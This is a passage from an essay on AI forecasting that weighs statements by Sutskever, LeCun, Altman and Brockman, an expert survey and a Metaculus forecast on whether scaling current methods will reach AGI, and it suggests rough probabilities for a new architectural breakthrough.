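Sutskever told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, give or take a few years. He expects a new age of research, which *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) dates from 2026 onward. He said a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, because models still generalise dramatically worse than people. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about ten hours without anyone designing a reward for each step.

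Sutskever believes some principle of machine learning explains this, but he won't discuss his ideas about it publicly, so no one can check the claim. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a critical forum post, objects that he offers no evidence for his prediction of AI that learns like a human in "five to twenty" years. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to pursue such ideas. He also told Patel that there was nothing deep learning couldn't do, so the change he has in mind is probably a new standard recipe rather than a replacement for deep learning.

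LeCun calls language models a dead end. In a 2024 interview he said his alternative, the world-model programme, would take at least a decade, and probably much longer, to reach human-level AI.

Altman apparently expects a new architecture to be a further gain, which AI will help to find, but he doesn't seem to treat it as a condition for AGI. Speaking to student programmers at Stanford in February 2026, he said he would bet that there was another architecture to find, as big a gain as the transformer had been over the LSTM. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission that AGI needs one. But Altman was answering a question about which neglected area of AI might suddenly take off. The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026) reports that he told second-year students at the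 same event that they would graduate into a world with AGI. In his later Stanford talk, he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided".

His colleague Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is more certain that present methods are enough. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview Kantrowitz had published by April 2026, he said the company had "definitively answered" how far text models could go, and that they would reach AGI. Asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on them, he said "absolutely, yes", because limited compute forces a company to choose. Partly for that reason, OpenAI had just given up video generation, which used a different kind of model. Like Sutskever, Brockman has a financial interest in being right.

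Surveys cover more people, but their questions are less precise. In a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of the experts surveyed thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* points out that most of those experts could still put the chance above 10%, since someone who thinks it's 20% would also answer "unlikely". The survey also predates most of the gains from reasoning training.

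On Metaculus, Barnett's question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* had a median forecast of 95% in November 2025, from 267 forecasters. The mean was only 84.8%, so a minority must have given much lower odds. The forecast is compatible with the experts' seemingly opposite answer, because if AGI requires a new architecture or a new way of training deep networks, scaling alone will fail and the first AGI will still use deep learning. The question also doesn't specify when AGI will arrive, so a forecaster who expects it in 2090 can answer 95%.

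These views are a reason to adjust the two formulas differently for different kinds of breakthrough. Someone who requires a change as large as the transformer could reasonably start near 40% for the next five years, and someone who counts all four of Morris's candidates could start near 60%. The assumptions behind both figures are too uncertain to justify a large adjustment either way. But for a new learning principle, even 20% looks high, because Sutskever and LeCun, who are among the best-known advocates of a new approach, are both looking for it within deep learning.
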